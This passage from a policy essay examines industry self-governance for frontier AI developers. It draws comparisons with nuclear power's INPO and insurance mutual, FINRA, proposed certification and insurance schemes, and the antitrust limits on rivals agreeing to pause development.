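Sharing liability for accidents would bring AI developers' interests closer together. Under the Price-Anderson Act, every reactor owner pays part of the damage from an accident at any plant, but AI developers have no equivalent arrangement. If five developers had to split $20bn of damage equally, each would owe $4bn and would have a strong reason to ask what the others were doing.

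INPO's sanctions would also be hard to reproduce. A reactor owner that left INPO could lose its insurance, whereas an AI developer that dismissed its evaluators would get some bad publicity, and the Hugging Face attack did not noticeably reduce OpenAI's sales. Large customers could make outside inspection a condition of buying, but few of them would bear the losses from a catastrophe.

The biggest difference is that AI developers lack a regulator like the one nuclear operators have. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models but cannot close a developer. Courts could restrain one after a lawsuit like California's, though probably slowly. The European Commission can order a company to withdraw a dangerous general-purpose model from the European market, but the company could go on training and using it elsewhere. An evaluator who found a lapse at an American developer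 comparable to the sleeping operators at Peach Bottom could publish the finding but would have to wait for someone else to act.

AI looks more promising in two respects. Leading developers build similar kinds of model, so one company's lessons should apply to the others. There are also few of them, so their chief executives could easily meet in one room. But INPO's visits every two years suit reactors because reactors last for decades, while an AI developer may release several models between visits. Inspectors also need to see more than finished models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo sells embedded evaluations or seeks access to carry them out, so it has an interest in this conclusion,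 but the attack did happen during internal testing.

A small group is useful only if it includes most of the companies that could cause a disaster. INPO includes every American reactor owner, and nobody can run a power reactor in secret. But Chinese AI developers have signed none of the American arrangements. Some companies also release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Ball (2025) notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that users can often strip out such a model's safeguards cheaply, and that its developer usually cannot monitor how people use it. An inspection before release would still help, but the developer could not withdraw the model if inspectors found a fault later.

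### A standards body without a government behind it

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. In September they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It would set qualifications for auditors, write guidelines for reporting incidents and define what companies' voluntary promises mean in practice. These measures would fill some of the gaps in the accord. Its planners had not agreed whether it should test models itself. Some thought CAISI lacked the resources to test them thoroughly, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*.

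Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the planned authority is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American stockbrokers. But brokers who deal with the public must by law belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA and approves its rules. The AI companies also wanted federal oversight, but went ahead without it after the White House told them to reach agreement within the industry first. A developer could refuse to join such a body, or leave it, without losing the right to do business.

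Meta may well stay out of an industry safety body. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg has rejected coordination across the industry and thinks each company should be responsible for its own products. Meta has nevertheless signed the accord, whose signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. It may be more willing to accept loose commitments than a body with its own rules.

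### Plans for stronger incentives

Several researchers have drawn on older industries to propose firmer arrangements for AI. Simpson and colleagues draw four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power, and use them to make five recommendations for industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum and two for national regulators. In both older industries, though, a regulator backed up the voluntary work.

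*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), from the research institute RAND, compares seven American systems for enforcing security standards, including ones in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries, and sketches four options for AI. In the industry-led option, a developer assesses itself, an outside auditor checks the result, and a committee decides whether to list the company on a public register. The committee could later suspend or remove the company. The table gives the paper's ratings.

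| Approach | Security achieved | Likelihood that companies comply | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government standards with legal force | High | High | High |
| Approval as a condition of federal contracts | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry-led certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Voluntary cooperation with government | Low | Low | Low |

These judgements are based on case studies and interviews, not measurements. They concern protection against theft and misuse more than models that misbehave by themselves, but the reasoning probably applies to both. A voluntary scheme has to keep its standards low enough for companies to join, which was also a problem with Responsible Care. Mitch and his co-authors see one advantage in industry control, which is that companies may take rules more seriously when they helped write them.

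Ball would make joining worthwhile by offering something in return. Under his plan, the government would authorise several private bodies to certify developers. A certified developer would gain protection from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misuse its models. A developer thinking only of money would join if

cost of meeting the standard < damages it would otherwise expect to pay for misuse

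If courts rarely held developers liable for what their customers do, the protection would be worth little and few would join. If courts often did, certification would remove a strong reason to be careful, and safety would depend on how strict the certifiers were. Ball wants certifiers to compete so that better methods can emerge, but developers might choose the most lenient one. His plan includes safeguards against this and has the government oversee the certifiers, so it still relies on a capable agency even though the certifiers are private.

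Trout would rely on insurers instead. An insurer can charge careless companies more, monitor them and refuse to cover them. But insurance can also make companies less careful, so it makes an industry safer only if the insurer's supervision outweighs this effect. He finds that insurers have often failed, either because they tried to win customers by charging too little or because they settled for superficial checks.

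He therefore proposes a law that requires a few major developers to buy catastrophe cover from a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual they own together. The law would also stop a developer from using an insurer it owns by itself. He says his employer did not fund the research.

Reactor owners already have a mutual of this kind, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which strengthens INPO by expecting its customers to belong to it. An AI mutual could strengthen outside evaluators in the same way. Its premiums would be harder to set, because AI has no long record of accidents and this year's models may fail in ways that last year's did not. Five developers also could not spread a large loss as widely as the owners of about 100 reactors can. A mutual might still be useful because it could demand inspections, even if it set premiums badly.

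Ball thinks competing certifiers would find better methods, while Trout fears that competing insurers would undercut one another. INPO has no competitor, so a badly run plant cannot look for an easier inspector. The accord lets each company pick its own auditor, which makes Trout's concern more pressing for now. Certifiers are already looking for customers. Desai reports that the American accountants' professional body has joined with Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, to offer an audit of a company's controls together with tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter.

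### May rivals agree to slow down?

Competition law could stop developers from cooperating even where cooperation would make AI safer. Felstead identifies four dangers for them under American law: agreements to limit output, fix prices or divide up markets, and the exchange of commercially sensitive information. He argues that the possibility of a case may deter companies even if the case would fail. Anthropic asked the government for guidance in 2024, the same year the competition agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between rivals.

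Much of what Felstead wants developers to share seems low-risk. His list includes joint safety tests, reports of accidents and near misses, methods for making models behave as intended, and pooled computing power for safety work. None of these requires companies to discuss prices or release dates. Ball suggests passing such information through a third party, since direct exchanges between companies are riskier. Airlines already do this through MITRE, which combines their data and returns only industry averages.

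Felstead's list also includes an agreement to pause development if a model crosses a danger threshold. In the earlier example, a company could cut its chance of ruin by 0.1 percentage points, but only by accepting a delay that handed rivals 1% of its value, so it declined. If all the main rivals delay together, only outsiders gain. When outsiders would take a fraction s of the lost business, the joint delay pays if

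0.1% > s × 1%

so s must be below a tenth. An agreement among the leaders could therefore work where no company would stop alone, as long as few customers could turn to developers outside it. A cartel depends on the same arithmetic, and this is why the law is suspicious.

American courts weigh the harms and benefits of many agreements between rivals, but they generally condemn a plain agreement to limit output without considering its benefits. Safety has not been a reliable defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to dangerous construction, but the Court held that rivals cannot defend a restriction by claiming that competition itself is harmful. Developers who agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making an argument very similar to the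 engineers'.

A narrow pause would have a better chance in court, though the outcome would be uncertain. If an independent body decided when a model had crossed the threshold, and companies remained free to compete on everything else, the pause would look more like a safety standard than a cartel. Government encouragement would not be enough to protect the companies. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected oil companies' defence that officials had known of and approved their scheme to support prices. Even if officials promised not to sue, customers and competitors could still sue for three times their losses.

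Developers have safer options. Each can slow down on its own, as Anthropic and OpenAI did for some work in August, and they can jointly ask Congress for a law that slows everyone. Congress could also protect specific kinds of cooperation. An existing law makes courts weigh the benefits of joint research and limits the damages companies face if they register it with the government. Felstead suggests building on such laws and adding guidance from the agencies. A law that protected shared incident reports would be easier to justify than one that protected a general slowdown, because it wouldn't weaken companies' reasons to compete.

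### Would a joint body keep newcomers out?

Companies that write the rules for their own industry may write them to suit themselves. If three of the largest developers decide who is qualified to audit AI companies and what an audit must cover, they could choose requirements that they already meet and smaller rivals cannot afford. Mitch and his co-authors also warn that strict security rules could create barriers for small firms. Something similar happened in the 1980s, when makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, packed a standards meeting with their supporters to keep plastic conduit out of an influential electrical code. The maker of the plastic conduit sued for lost sales and won, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict in 1988.

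Defenders of a joint body can reply that it need only cover companies that build the most capable models, which would exempt most start-ups. Ball notes that a fixed technical threshold would gradually catch smaller firms, because today's leading model soon becomes ordinary, so he prefers rules for leading companies to rules for particular models. The body could also base its fees on company size, as INPO does. Desai adds that keeping costs down would help safety, because small firms that could not afford an audit would go unexamined.

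INPO's members want new reactor companies to join, which is somewhat reassuring, but those companies take few of their customers. AI incumbents also have an interest in what newcomers do, yet they could lose far more business to them. The risk that incumbents would shut out newcomers would grow with the body's power, because its certificate could keep companies out of the market if insurers or governments required it. Partly for this reason, FINRA's rules need a federal agency's approval. An AI body could likewise inspect companies and leave a regulator to decide who may operate.
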